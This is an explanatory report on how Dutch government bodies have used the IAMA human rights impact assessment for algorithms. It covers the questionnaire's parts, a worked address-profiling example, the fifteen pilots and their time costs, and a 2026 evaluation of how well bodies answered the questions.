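# How Dutch government bodies have used the IAMA, the human rights impact assessment for algorithms

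## What does the IAMA ask a government body to do?

The Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA; in English, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment or FRAIA) is a questionnaire that Dutch government bodies discuss and fill in to judge how an algorithm affects fundamental rights, the rights that the constitution and international treaties protect, such as privacy and equal treatment. The Dutch government defines an algorithm as a set of rules and instructions that a computer follows automatically to solve a problem or answer a question. This includes simple rules, such as one that flags any file with more than three errors, as well as artificial intelligence, such as a model that has learned from camera footage. A body can go through the IAMA before it builds or buys an algorithm, or later, to review one already in use.

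Four researchers at Utrecht University wrote the IAMA in 2020 and 2021 for the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations. They were Janneke Gerards, professor of fundamental rights, and Mirko Tobias Schäfer, Arthur Vankan and Iris Muis of the Data School, the university group that still leads IAMA sessions for government bodies. *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) is a revised version, but nearly everything known about the IAMA's use concerns the 2021 version.

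The background to the IAMA was the childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and reclaimed their benefits. The authority's algorithms led to racial profiling, according to Utrecht University's *IAMA makes careful decision about deployment of algorithms possible*, the article that introduced the IAMA. The Rathenau Instituut wrote in *Algoritmes afwegen* (2022) that the scandal made the risks of such systems painfully visible. In October 2021 Amnesty International called for a binding human rights test, both before an algorithm is designed and while it is in use. The IAMA is roughly that kind of test, but it is not binding.

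### Why, what and how: Parts 1 to 3

The 2021 version has 57 questions in four parts: eight in Part 1, 23 in Part 2, 19 in Part 3 and seven in Part 4. These counts match the official English text, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022). The assessment takes more work than the counts suggest, because many questions contain several others. To answer the first, a team has to explain its proposal, the problem behind it, what prompted it to act now and why the solution has to be an algorithm.

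In Part 1, which covers purpose, the team sets an objective concrete enough to measure results against later. Charting indicators of terrorism risk at specific locations would qualify, but "protection of national security" alone would be too vague. If there are several objectives, the team ranks them. It then names the public values that are reasons to use the algorithm, such as efficient use of public money, and those the algorithm may harm, such as equality.

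The last four questions of Part 1 cover legal basis and responsibilities, and they have the strictest consequences in the document. If an algorithm is likely to affect people's lives, freedom or fundamental rights, the law must allow its use clearly enough for citizens to foresee it. The government body may not use the algorithm without such a legal basis, or if it cannot secure a clear division of responsibilities among the parties involved. The team also names who is ultimately responsible and considers an exit strategy, because an organisation deep into a project easily comes to feel that it can no longer stop.

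Part 2 is technical. Eight of its questions cover the source, quality and biases of the data, and who has access to them. The guidance on bias mentions a system that learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, because most of the huskies stood on grass and most of the wolves in snow. The other fifteen questions cover the algorithm. The team first states whether people wrote the rules or the system derived them from data. If people wrote them, the team has to examine the expertise behind them. If the system is self-learning, the team has to examine what data it learned from and whether those data fit the setting where the body will use it.

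Six questions concern accuracy, because a good overall percentage can hide the errors that matter. Suppose a program checks whether people have paid their parking fines but reads only the box for the payment reference. It will count everyone who typed the reference in the comments box as a non-payer. A test for a fatal disease may be right 99% of the time and still miss the people who are ill. The team therefore has to report how often the algorithm is wrong and decide whether that is acceptable for this use. It must also decide to whom the body will explain the algorithm. The body has to explain it even if an outside supplier built it.

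Part 3 covers how the algorithm will be used. It rests on the premise that undesired effects always come from an algorithm's application, its context or the decisions people attach to it, and never from the algorithm itself. That premise is debatable and fits poorly with the questions about bias in Part 2, but it does direct attention to how the system affects citizens. The team states which decisions will follow from the output, whether staff can overrule it, and whether they know enough to do so. It also describes the expected effects on citizens, including stigma and discrimination, and how decisions will leave room for individual circumstances (the *menselijke maat*, or "human measure"). Further questions cover procedures and legal protection, the area and period of use, communication with the public, and later audits.

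### The seven steps of Part 4

In Part 4 the team weighs the algorithm's effect on fundamental rights against its purpose. The team answers the seven questions in order, separately for each right at stake. The order is similar to that of the test European courts apply when a state limits a right.

1. Which right does the algorithm affect? An annex sorts rights into four groups: rights of the person (privacy, bodily integrity), freedoms, equality rights and procedural rights. The team must in any case check equal treatment, protection of personal data, and the rights to good administration and a fair procedure.
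2. Does a specific law already govern that right? Equal-treatment legislation is one example. Another is the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when data processing carries high privacy risks. If such a law covers the matter exhaustively, the team applies that law and can leave out the remaining steps for that right.
3. How serious is the interference? The team chooses red, yellow or green according to how close the algorithm comes to the core of the right, meaning the value behind it. The guidance takes its illustration from the Covid-19 pandemic: for freedom of movement, a full lockdown with fines is serious and a duty to report an event is light.
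4. What is the aim? The team carries over the objectives from Part 1.
5. Is the algorithm effective? This calls for a realistic forecast of whether it will achieve the aim. Under code red the team needs much firmer evidence than under green, and a large number of expected errors may be reason enough to drop the plan.
6. Is it necessary? It is not if the body could reach the same aim in a way that intrudes less, with another algorithm or with none. The team also looks for safeguards, such as a trial with limited data. After adding one, it goes through the steps again to see whether the safeguard really helps.
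7. Is it proportionate? An algorithm can work, and be the only thing that works, and still do more harm to a right than its aim is worth. The more serious the interference, the weightier the aim has to be.

Step 3 has the most influence on the assessment, because the colour the team chooses determines how much it must prove afterwards. According to the guidance, no colour is objectively right, and discussing the choice openly and explaining it fully matter more. Two careful teams could therefore give the same algorithm different colours and reach opposite conclusions.

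A fictitious example in the document, an algorithm that predicts social security fraud, ends in a refusal. The algorithm gets a red code for indirect discrimination by national origin, and the answer at step 7 is no because the stigma for a protected group outweighs the benefits, even with safeguards. It gets a green code and a yes for the right to an effective legal remedy. One "no" is presumably enough to stop the algorithm, although the form has no rule for combining the rows.

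### An example: risk profiles for wrong addresses

Van den Berg and van Berkel describe four real cases in *Algoritmes in actie* (2025), a Data School booklet, including the national address-quality programme (*Landelijke Aanpak Adreskwaliteit*). They pair this case with five IAMA questions and report that a DPIA took place, but they report no completed IAMA. The walk through Part 4 is therefore an illustration that combines their facts with the reasoning a team might follow.

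The programme began in 2014. Its algorithms use risk profiles to search the population register for addresses that are probably wrong. A profile may pick out a home with too many residents for its floor area, returned mail, people who live together without being close relatives, or someone who has moved very often in a short time. The programme passes these addresses to the municipality, where staff investigate and decide whether to visit the home.

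At step 1, van den Berg and van Berkel identify four rights that the programme may affect. Home visits affect private life, and combining personal data affects privacy. The profiles harm equality before the law if they wrongly single out one group more often than others. Obscure profiles also harm good administration, although a correct register supports it by helping the government to help people.

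Step 2 refers the data protection questions to the DPIA. A specific law also applies and, since an amendment of May 2023, the minister sets the full list of indicators a profile may contain. Gender and origin are not on it. The equality question remains, because a permitted indicator can stand in for a forbidden one. Crowded homes, for example, may well be more common among some groups of migrants. This makes one of the paired questions from Part 2 relevant, namely what assumptions lie behind the choice and weighting of the indicators, and whether they are justified. PBLQ, a consultancy that evaluated the programme in 2022, was largely positive but saw room for improvement in this reasoning and its transparency.

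The colour at step 3 would be debatable. If the profiles did send inspectors to one ethnic group more often, the case would resemble the fictitious fraud algorithm, which got code red. But a flag first leads to further investigation by municipal staff, with no automatic penalty, which could support yellow.

At step 4 the team would have to rank its aims. A correct address ensures that benefits and polling cards reach the right person, and it also helps the state collect fines and detect fraud. A home visit is easier to defend for some of these purposes than for others.

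For step 5, van den Berg and van Berkel cite the supplier's view that the algorithms are effective. Under a red or yellow code, a team should want more evidence, such as the share of flagged addresses that turned out to be wrong, ideally compared with the share in a random sample.

At step 6, the government body would ask whether a more limited approach would be enough for municipalities, perhaps following up only returned mail. It would also list the safeguards. The programme continuously evaluates its profiles and scraps them where necessary. It also describes them in the Algorithm Register, the public website where Dutch government bodies describe algorithms they use. A municipal employee decides on each home visit.

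In step 7, the team then decides whether an accurate register is worth the remaining risk of unequal treatment. Van den Berg and van Berkel do not say whether it is. A team could defend answering yes, as long as somebody keeps checking whom the profiles flag. That answer would no longer hold if one group received more unjustified flags.

### Who takes part and what comes out

The body that commissions the algorithm bears the main responsibility for carrying out the IAMA, and it needs a mixed team. Utrecht University reports that Muis told *LAA magazine* that "really everyone involved needs to be at the table", and the document lists sixteen roles, including the data scientist, the data protection officer and an ethics adviser. Three roles appear in all four parts: the project leader, the legal adviser and the domain expert, an employee who knows the field in which the algorithm will work.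 The instructions require only those three for Part 4, the fundamental rights check. Elsewhere, the document lists citizen panels and interest groups as possible participants, and its guidance calls it desirable to involve citizens in Part 4 too. A team can still follow the instructions and complete Part 4 without any citizens or the data scientist, who knows how often the algorithm errs.

*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024), an account of fifteen trial runs, recommends adding a facilitator who leads the discussion but is not responsible for the algorithm.

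The IAMA has two purposes, which Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) of the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners describe as facilitating an ethical conversation and justifying the assessment. For the second purpose, the team writes down its answers and the considerations behind them so that the body can later account for its decision. The two purposes can conflict, because a few keywords may be enough to remind participants of a good discussion, while an outsider who wants to know why the body went ahead needs complete answers.

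Neither purpose involves a pass or a fail. Straatman and colleagues write that the IAMA "does not test; it facilitates". If the team finds that an algorithm is unnecessary or harms rights disproportionately, the body has reason to change or abandon it. A favourable conclusion does not mean that the body should go ahead, so Straatman and colleagues consider the IAMA insufficient as proof of compliance. The 2021 document is less consistent. It has two stops in Part 1, and in its flow chart a team has completed the IAMA "successfully" if Part 4 comes out positive, which a reader could easily take for a pass.

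The IAMA also overlaps with two legal duties. A DPIA is narrower because it deals with personal data, so it cannot replace the IAMA, but a team can reuse answers from one in the other. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from certain users of high-risk AI systems, mainly public bodies and private providers of public services, before they start using such a system. They must describe how, when and how often they will use the system, which groups it may harm and in what way, how people will supervise it, and what they will do if things go wrong, including how citizens can complain. Parts 3 and 4 of the IAMA already cover much of this, and Blijden and colleagues think an adapted IAMA could serve as the Article 27 assessment. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but after an amendment of the Act, the rules for high-risk systems in sensitive fields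 such as education and law enforcement will apply from 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

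## What did the fifteen pilots show about using it, and what did it cost in time?

Government bodies first used the IAMA in early 2021, before the ministry published it. The Data School tested it with the municipalities of Amsterdam and Rotterdam, the National Office for Identity Data and the Tax and Customs Administration. After publication, the Data School led several more assessments, including work for Rotterdam. Staff of the National ICT Guild (Rijks ICT Gilde), an Interior Ministry unit that lends technology staff to government bodies, also gained experience with the IAMA at the benefits agency and in the judiciary. Straatman and colleagues list this early work in an appendix but report almost nothing about its results. The Data School developed from it a standard schedule with five hours of meetings, which it later used in the pilots.

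Five other bodies said in October 2022 that they used both the IAMA and the DPIA: the ministries of Social Affairs and of Infrastructure, the National Office for Identity Data, Rotterdam and the province of North Brabant. A national working group had asked its members which risk analyses their organisations carried out on algorithms. The province of South Holland released the answers under the Dutch open-government law. They are only a few words long, so it is unclear how often any of these bodies had completed an IAMA.

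### Who took part

In July 2022 the ministry, which wanted the IAMA to be used more widely, wrote to municipalities and provinces that kept a register of their algorithms. It offered them help with an IAMA on one or two algorithms of their choice, and expected the work to take each employee involved about five hours. An adviser in South Holland replied the same day that the pilot sounded interesting. Participation was voluntary, but in another email that summer a member of the province's staff wrote that parliament had adopted a motion to make the IAMA compulsory and that the province would have to prepare.

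The ministry then commissioned the Data School and the National ICT Guild to run the pilots, which took place mainly in 2023. According to Straatman and colleagues, the organisers at first invited only municipalities. That does not quite match the July 2022 email, which also went to provinces, unless the email belonged to an earlier round. Too few municipalities applied, so the organisers opened the pilots to other government bodies but still struggled to fill the places. Straatman and colleagues suggest several reasons. Many organisations did not know about the IAMA or felt no urgency about assessing algorithms. Some had no suitable algorithm, or lacked internal support for reviewing the one they had. Several were eager but too short of staff to start before 2024.

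The final group consisted of eight pilots in seven municipalities, two in provinces, four in national bodies and one at the Open State Foundation, a non-governmental organisation that promotes open government. The foundation had not finished its process when the findings came out in June 2024.

| Participant | Policy area | Facilitators |
|---|---|---|
| Almere | Social services | National ICT Guild |
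| Assen | Community approach | Data School |
| Den Bosch | Enforcement, public order and safety | Data School |
| Enschede | Social services | Data School |
| Haarlem | Enforcement, public order and safety | Data School |
| The Hague (first pilot) | Social services | National ICT Guild |
| The Hague (second pilot) | Logistics and transport | National ICT Guild |
| Veenendaal | Social services | Data School |
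| Province of North Brabant | Ecology and environment | National ICT Guild |
| Province of South Holland | Spatial planning | Data School |
| Education Inspectorate | Supervision | Data School |
| Logius (government IT services) | Electronic identification | Data School |
| Royal Netherlands Marechaussee (military police) | Security | National ICT Guild |
| Tax and Customs Administration | International services | National ICT Guild |
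| Open State Foundation | Generative AI in the public sector | National ICT Guild |

This list shows the Data School leading eight pilots and the Guild seven, although Straatman and colleagues elsewhere say each led eight. The algorithms ranged from hand-written business rules to machine learning, and nearly all already existed. Straatman and colleagues do not describe each algorithm, and removed anything that would link a comment to an organisation, so readers cannot tell whether the complaints came from, for example, the teams with the most complicated systems.

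### How a pilot ran

Each pilot began with a half-hour online intake, for which the Guild used a checklist with questions about the algorithm's input, output and stage of development, and about the organisation's greatest concern. The Guild also told organisations that they would not get a certificate, a verdict on the algorithm, or a full, in-depth IAMA. But the checklist names a completed IAMA as an intended result, which presumably meant a filled-in form rather than a thorough investigation.

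Three sessions followed, of two hours, two hours and one hour, preferably on site. The Data School covered Part 1 and the data questions of Part 2 in the first session, and the rest of Part 2 and all of Part 3 in the second. The Guild normally spent the whole first session on Part 1 and left Parts 2 and 3 for the second. Based on the question counts of the 2021 version, a team would have about three and a half minutes per question in the Data School's second session and under three in the Guild's. The final hour was for Part 4, the fundamental rights check. If an algorithm affected four rights and the team answered all seven questions for each, the team would have about two minutes per answer. Both groups of facilitators departed from the schedule when a case required it.

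The Data School sent two facilitators to each of its pilots. The moderator introduced the questions, explained unfamiliar concepts and checked that the answers were recorded correctly. The other facilitator took notes on which questions caused difficulty and who contributed. A member of the organisation typed the answers into the form on a shared screen, and the group corrected them until everyone agreed. The Guild usually sent three people: one to ask critical questions about the content, one to watch the time and give everyone a turn, and one to evaluate the process. In the Guild's pilots, the note-taker came from either the Guild or the organisation.

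The Data School generally did not get involved in the content. In principle it had no access to the completed forms, so its findings concern the process and provide little evidence about the quality of the answers. The Guild was willing to advise on content, including technical concepts, if a team asked.

Each pilot ended with an evaluation of about half an hour, for which both groups used the same questionnaire. Participants said what they had learned, what could have gone better, whether the IAMA had missed any pitfalls, whether they would use it again, whether they could now do so alone, and what they planned to do with the results. The questionnaire had no question about how many hours they had spent, which is odd given how often they complained about time.

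### What participants thought of it

Straatman and colleagues report that participants who had doubted the value of the IAMA or of the sessions were "always positively surprised afterwards", often because colleagues had shown them a side of the algorithm they did not know. In an interview about the pilots, Julia Straatman said that some sceptics had completely changed their minds after one session. Her fellow facilitator Giulia Bössenecker, of the Guild, gave a plausible explanation: staff from different disciplines often knew little about each other's fields, and the sessions brought their knowledge together.

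The word "always" is hard to justify here, because Straatman and colleagues do not report how many sceptics there were or how many people answered the questionnaire. Participants also gave their opinion to the people who had just guided them, which encourages politeness, and there was apparently no second evaluation some months later. Straatman and colleagues acknowledge a further problem, which is that the organisations had volunteered. There was some real scepticism, since in some pilots only the person who had signed the organisation up was enthusiastic, but an organisation where nobody was interested would not have applied.

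Some teams found problems they had not been looking for. Their algorithms affected no fundamental right, but the discussion raised ethical objections serious enough that the teams had to review the case with the people responsible. The IAMA does not automatically catch such objections, so the facilitator had to leave room to discuss them.

Most organisations in the pilots found some questions unclear and open to different readings. Many participants did not at first see the difference between public values, which come up in Part 1, and fundamental rights. They also wanted fewer questions, found it hard to get everyone together, and did not know when an answer was good enough. Some organisations had not decided beforehand why they were doing an IAMA or who would receive it, and for them the pilot was mostly an introduction to the method.

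The form itself, an interactive PDF of 95 pages, put people off, though Straatman pointed out that about three quarters of those pages were explanation. For a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Collaborative web-based tool support for IAMA assessments on public sector algorithms*, Bron (2024) built a web version of Parts 1 and 4 and showed it to six government employees, who mostly saw it as an improvement on the PDF. However, five of the six worked for the Guild, and each demonstration took at most an hour and a half, so the test cannot show whether a web version would save a real team any time.

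### Who was in the room

Organisations often assumed that all sixteen roles in the 2021 document had to attend. Not every organisation had them all, and some wondered what a personnel officer or a citizens' panel would add. The facilitators advised those who were unsure to invite the employees who could answer the questions. In their experience, this still produced a mixed team. The advice is practical but favours people who already know the algorithm. Straatman and colleagues list "citizen" among the roles present, but they left out duplicates, so it is unclear whether citizens attended one pilot or several.

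Groups ranged from three to twenty people per session. Some small groups included only the people needed to answer the questions, which left nobody to challenge them. In large groups, a few people did the talking, and participants who did not know the case slowed the rest down by discussing what words meant. One participant had been told to attend and did not understand why. The facilitators disagreed about the ideal size but recommend four to eight people on average.

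Outside developers were useful for the technical questions, and the organisations came to understand their own algorithms better. The developers generally found the sessions instructive too. Several added that the meetings and paperwork took a lot of time, which they would have to charge to the client. Straatman and colleagues give no figures for these charges. One developer warned that early in a project, when an IAMA can still influence the design, much of what it covers is not yet settled.

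### Can organisations do it without a facilitator?

The ministry hoped that organisations would carry out their next IAMA alone. Some expected to manage this, and several suggested training their own staff. Others still wanted help with interpreting the questions, judging how seriously an algorithm affects a right, or keeping to time. They appreciated an outsider who could cut a discussion short or ask a basic question about something the team took for granted. Straatman and colleagues suggest a government-wide pool of facilitators for small bodies, which have too few high-risk algorithms to make much use of a trained employee.

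Organisations have continued to rely on outside help. In the 2026 evaluation, Blijden and colleagues reviewed ten completed IAMAs from five government bodies. Four of the five had appointed someone to guide the process, and three of those four had hired that person from outside.

*Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (Muis, Straatman and Kamphorst, 2025) draws recommendations for practitioners from the same fifteen pilots. It ends by calling for an informal community in which IAMA users share practical advice. Participants had asked for such a community during the pilots, and the 2024 recommendations included exploring one. The article therefore develops the earlier advice but does not add new cases. Utrecht University's *New publication on Responsible AI by Data School* (2025) calls the participants "frontrunner organisations", which is a fair description of organisations that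 volunteer for a pilot. It also advocates for action, urging readers to "stop waiting for Brussels" and start on responsible AI.

The facilitators had an interest in a good result. Iris Muis helped to write the IAMA, the findings of the pilots and the 2025 article. Data School's *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA)* says that organisations can generally use the IAMA independently, but offers them a course day and experienced moderators. Facilitating also gives the Data School's researchers access to government algorithms, as *Applied ethics for government algorithms & AI projects* (Muis, Schäfer and Straatman, 2024) mentions. The Guild was hardly neutral either, because it is part of the ministry that commissioned the IAMA and wanted to promote it, and its staff had taken the Data School's training before the pilots.

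The findings still have some value, because the facilitators published plenty of criticism and some of their advice runs against the Data School's commercial interest. For instance, a government-wide pool would compete with the Data School's moderators, and Straatman said that a facilitator can come from inside the organisation, as long as it is not the project manager. Blijden and colleagues, who did not write the IAMA, heard similar views in their interviews. People found the conversation valuable, but the process took a lot of time and some questions were unclear. Those organisations had also volunteered, so the similar results are little evidence about bodies that never took part.

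The choice of algorithms is harder to correct for. Organisations proposed their own cases and had to consider them at least good enough to show, which Straatman and colleagues think made a very risky or controversial algorithm less likely. Four pilots were in social services and two in enforcement, both sensitive fields, but a municipality can use a harmless algorithm in a sensitive field. The pilots may therefore overstate how calmly and quickly a team gets through the questions.

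### What it cost in time

Five hours of sessions with four to eight people takes 20 to 40 person-hours. With the smallest and largest groups in the pilots, the range would be 15 to 100 person-hours. These figures assume everyone attends every session, which the IAMA does not require. The total may be lower for a team that invites people only to the parts where they are needed.

The 2026 version does not suggest shorter meetings. Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026) reports that the ministry simplified the questionnaire in response to user feedback and moved the explanations into a separate document. The new questionnaire by Gerards and colleagues recommends a group of four to seven people and still suggests three sessions, two of two hours and one of one hour. The accompanying guidance, *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*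 (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), suggests six hours, split into two sessions of three hours or three of two.

| Basis | People | Session hours | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation after the pilots | 4–8 | 5 | 20–40 |
| Smallest and largest pilot groups | 3–20 | 5 | 15–100 |
| 2026 questionnaire | 4–7 | 5 | 20–35 |
| 2026 guidance, with the same group | 4–7 | 6 | 24–42 |

All these totals leave out some of the work. In the pilots, the ministry paid for two or three facilitators to attend the sessions, which adds 10 to 15 person-hours. The intake and the evaluation took another hour. Participants also had to prepare, and the organisation had to finish the document afterwards. No source measures how long this took, so 20 to 40 hours is best read as a minimum for a normal team.

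Blijden and colleagues found that the time from start to finish varied far more, from one week to eighteen months, depending on the complexity of the case and how hard it was to get people from different disciplines into one room. Sessions lasted two hours on average, which was sometimes too short, so most of the eighteen months must have passed between meetings. Three sessions at the one-to-two-week interval that Straatman and colleagues recommend would take two to four weeks.

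Most pilots spread the sessions over three days, some over two, and a few held them all in one day. One organisation found the one-day format perfect for its case, but Straatman and colleagues are wary of it because feelings sometimes run high and people need time to cool off or talk outside the meeting. But when more than a month passed between sessions, participants forgot what they had discussed and needed time for summaries.

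Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than the session hours. The organisations in the 2026 evaluation said they had too few hours and people to do a thorough IAMA. Two of the five were recruiting a data ethicist, and only one could afford outside advice from a human rights specialist. A government body can find 40 hours in a year fairly easily, but freeing a lawyer, a data scientist and a domain expert on the same afternoon is harder, especially if the organisation does not employ all three.

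Straatman and colleagues respond to the complaint about time by arguing that ethical discussions take long because the questions often have no right answer. They count this time as part of the project, not the IAMA, which only raises the issues. Blijden and colleagues go further and argue that delay and inefficiency can be an important part of moral deliberation. This is partly reasonable, since a team that builds a risky algorithm should have the discussion anyway. But the organisations in the 2026 evaluation said they had rarely or never had such conversations before the IAMA, so for them the hours were additional. If the IAMA is credited with starting these conversations, the time they take should be counted as part of the time it requires.

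The facilitators disagreed about whether five hours is enough. It was ample in many pilots, and some teams had time left, but in several others it was too short to capture the algorithm's full impact. The Guild sometimes wanted to go deeper, for example into the quality of the data or the performance of the algorithm, but often had time to discuss these only in the abstract. The Data School thought the organisation should do that research itself, with the sessions as a starting point. Their backgrounds may explain part of the difference, since the Guild's facilitators included data scientists and mathematicians, while the Data School's came mainly from ethics, philosophy and human rights.

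Both agreed that five hours can make a team aware of the risks, provided it has done much of the work beforehand. To know whether its algorithm treats people equally, an organisation has to test it as well as discuss it. The 2026 guidance allows for some of this extra work. The team turns each question it cannot answer into an action item with a named owner, and a lawyer will probably need to do research for Part 4 between sessions. These hours are in addition to the suggested five or six.

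## How well did government bodies answer the questions?

The pilots produced little evidence about the quality of the answers, so the main source is the 2026 evaluation. The Ministry of the Interior commissioned it and invited dozens of organisations to submit completed IAMAs. Five organisations submitted ten IAMAs and six privacy assessments, which included DPIAs and similar questionnaires the organisations had designed themselves. The five were national, regional and executive bodies, and their algorithms ranged from simple decision trees to generative AI. The ministry never saw the documents, and Blijden and colleagues promised not to make any organisation recognisable, so readers cannot check the answers in individual cases.

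### How the evaluators rated the answers

Blijden and colleagues studied "internal quality", their term for whether an answer fits the question and whether the document is consistent. They did not check whether the answers were true. A team could report that its model is right 95% of the time, explain the figure well and get the highest rating even if the figure was wrong.

They first checked whether each IAMA contained enough information to judge, such as an aim, a description of the case and the risks to fundamental rights. They then split every question into its elements, meaning the separate things it asks for. Each of the 57 questions in the ten documents got one of four ratings, which makes 570 in total:

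- Complete: the answer covers every element, with reasoning a reader can follow.
- Sufficient: the answer mentions the central elements but barely supports them.
- Incomplete: the answer is missing, does not fit the question or leaves out elements without giving a reason.
- Other: the evaluators could not rate the answer, usually because it was unreadable. Some organisations had saved the form as a flat PDF, which cut off any text that did not fit in the box.

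The evaluators also interviewed the organisations, though one replied in writing. They also spoke to another organisation that had done an IAMA but supplied no documents.

The evaluators could rate a thin or missing IAMA answer as sufficient or complete if the privacy assessment contained the information. This happened often in Part 2, so the IAMA forms on their own were weaker than the scores suggest. The ratings for Part 4 are coarse because teams should answer each question separately for every right at stake, but the evaluators gave only one rating per question. Blijden and colleagues do not report whether two people rated the same answers independently, which matters because distinguishing "sufficient" from "complete" requires judgement.

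### The scores

| Part | Answers | Complete | Sufficient | Incomplete | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | 80 | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| 2. Data and algorithm | 230 | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| 3. Use | 190 | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| 4. Fundamental rights | 70 | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |

(Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

About 47% of all answers were complete and 30% incomplete, weighted by the number of questions in each part. Four of the ten IAMAs were of high quality, with complete and well-argued answers to the great majority of questions. The other six had many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. Still, in nine of the ten, more than half the answers were at least sufficient. Quality varied most in Part 4, where some teams answered every question with extensive and consistent reasoning and others wrote very short answers with hardly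 any reasoning.

With only ten documents, small differences mean little. The share of incomplete answers differs by four percentage points between Parts 2 and 4, which is about three answers in Part 4. Blijden and colleagues warn that the results do not apply to IAMAs in general, and that organisations confident in their work may have been more willing to submit it. If so, the unsubmitted IAMAs are probably worse than these.

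### Where the answers went wrong

Three of the ten IAMAs never made clear what problem the algorithm was meant to solve. This early omission undermines all of Part 4, because a team that has not said what the problem is cannot show that the model is effective or that nothing less intrusive would do, and it does not know what benefit to weigh against the harm to a right. It can still fill in the box on proportionality, but nobody can check the answer. For example, a municipality might write only that a model will "support inspectors". Hiring more inspectors is an alternative if the problem is a backlog, while random checks might work better if inspectors are missing serious violations. A team's answer on proportionality is also impossible to check if it skips the early steps of Part 4, because it cannot argue convincingly that an interference is proportionate without having established which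 right is at stake and how seriously the algorithm affects it.

Interviewees said the openings were vague because their organisations had never properly discussed why they wanted the algorithm, and it already existed by the time of the IAMA. The participants had often not been involved in developing it either. Organisations described assessing an existing algorithm as "overdue maintenance", and most thought the IAMA was better suited to algorithms still in development.

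Other gaps in Part 1 concerned its strictest requirements. Six IAMAs did not fully explain who was responsible for the algorithm, because they left out what would happen after it was completed. Four gave an incomplete legal basis, either citing no provision or citing a general one without explaining why it allowed the algorithm. This is serious because a missing legal basis is a reason to stop in Part 1. The teams were not entirely to blame, since the 2021 version did not make clear when a legal basis was necessary or sufficient.

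In Part 2, teams interpreted the terms differently. When asked about bias, some discussed the quality of their data, others listed the indicators they used, and others wrote about discrimination. Many seemed to assume that good data are also unbiased and representative, which is not always true. A municipality's record of past inspections can be accurate and still contain far too many visits to one neighbourhood, because inspectors used to go there more. Teams also answered questions of substance by describing procedures. When asked to assess the quality of their data, for instance, some said who had checked the data but not what that person had found.

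Part 3 had the best scores, perhaps because much of it involves description. The only question answered completely in all ten IAMAs was about the period of use. Answers about consequences were weaker. In four IAMAs, the answers on the effects on citizens were incomplete, often because the team described what the algorithm would do for the organisation instead. When asked what auditors and supervisors could do about the algorithm, some teams explained how citizens could complain. When asked how open they could be about the algorithm, several answered "very open", and some teams' only plan for communication was to publish in the Algorithm Register. The evaluators usually rated such answers at least sufficient, although few people flagged by an algorithm are likely to find out about it from the register.

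The most common weakness in Part 4 was the test of necessity, because teams did not examine alternatives or safeguards. Some teams argued that the algorithm was effective only because it improved on the old way of working. That is not enough, since an algorithm can improve on a poor method and still be wrong most of the time. Weak IAMAs also covered only some of the rights at stake, or contained answers in one step that contradicted those in another.

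The strong IAMAs show that teams could use the 2021 form to link each right to a specific legal provision and judge the effect from the position of the person concerned. These teams also supported claims of effectiveness with empirical arguments, and considered other configurations of the algorithm and solutions without technology.

### Why the privacy assessments were better

All six privacy assessments were reasonable to excellent, with answers almost always explained at length. A thorough privacy assessment could accompany a hastily completed IAMA, so a general inability to write assessments does not explain the weak IAMAs. The comparison is loose, because Blijden and colleagues received only six privacy assessments and give no scores for them, but the contrast is large enough to need explaining.

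Expertise is the most convincing explanation. Organisations had privacy lawyers and data protection officers, but most had no human rights lawyer and said thinking in terms of human rights was relatively new to them. Teams generally identified the legal grounds for data processing correctly in the privacy assessment, but struggled with the law on other rights in Part 4 of the IAMA.

Teams also had little guidance on weighing human rights, and did not know what a good answer in Part 4 looked like. For a privacy assessment (DPIA), by comparison, an organisation can consult the Dutch data protection authority or the European Data Protection Board. Teams could not easily learn from each other either, because organisations were very reluctant to share completed IAMAs, some of which contain confidential information. The law may also play a part. A DPIA can be compulsory, unlike the IAMA, so an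 organisation with few staff hours has an obvious reason to put more care into the DPIA.

The evaluators found no consistent link between the amount of facilitation and the quality of the document. At some organisations, facilitators concentrated on running the sessions smoothly. Interviewees said that help with the process was increasingly available but that they lacked help with the content. This is a problem for the Data School's approach in the pilots, where its facilitators generally stayed out of the content. A neutral moderator can make sure that everyone speaks, but needs to know the law to tell a team that it has overlooked a right.

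Interviewees found that the mixed team, which is central to the IAMA, worked reasonably well in the earlier parts but less well in Part 4, where participants soon argued from their own position or interests. The discussion sometimes moved quickly to how the algorithm would benefit fundamental rights. Organisations were still working out how to involve the groups who might be harmed.

The form itself added to the problems. All five organisations complained of repetition, especially in Part 2. Only three IAMAs had an answer in every box of that part, and in the others up to 30% of the answers were missing. Teams often answered the questions on the algorithm only by referring back to what they had written about the data. Some later questions resemble earlier ones but require a different answer. For example, a team states the problem and the aim in Part 1, but in Part 3 it has to judge whether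 the expected effects will help to solve that problem. A team in a hurry can easily mistake the Part 3 question for a repeat of the one in Part 1.

The IAMA also partly overlaps with the DPIA and with the questions organisations answer for the Algorithm Register. Because the overlap is only partial, staff had to keep writing slightly different versions of the same answer, and sometimes left the answer out of one document. They were also unsure which assessment to do first. Guidance on using the IAMA and the DPIA together had existed since 2023, but several organisations hardly knew of it. Some staff wanted to merge the two, while others preferred to keep them apart. Merging them would save work, but privacy, which organisations already handle best, could then take up even more of the discussion.

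### Can a poor form follow a good discussion?

Blijden and colleagues think an IAMA with weak written answers can still have prompted a useful discussion. All the organisations valued the IAMA as a way to start an ethical discussion and make staff more aware of what algorithms do, but useful points from the sessions did not always end up on the form. Conversely, one or two specialists can write an excellent IAMA in an organisation where hardly anyone else thinks about the subject. The evaluators therefore warn that focusing too much on one kind of expertise can limit joint reflection.

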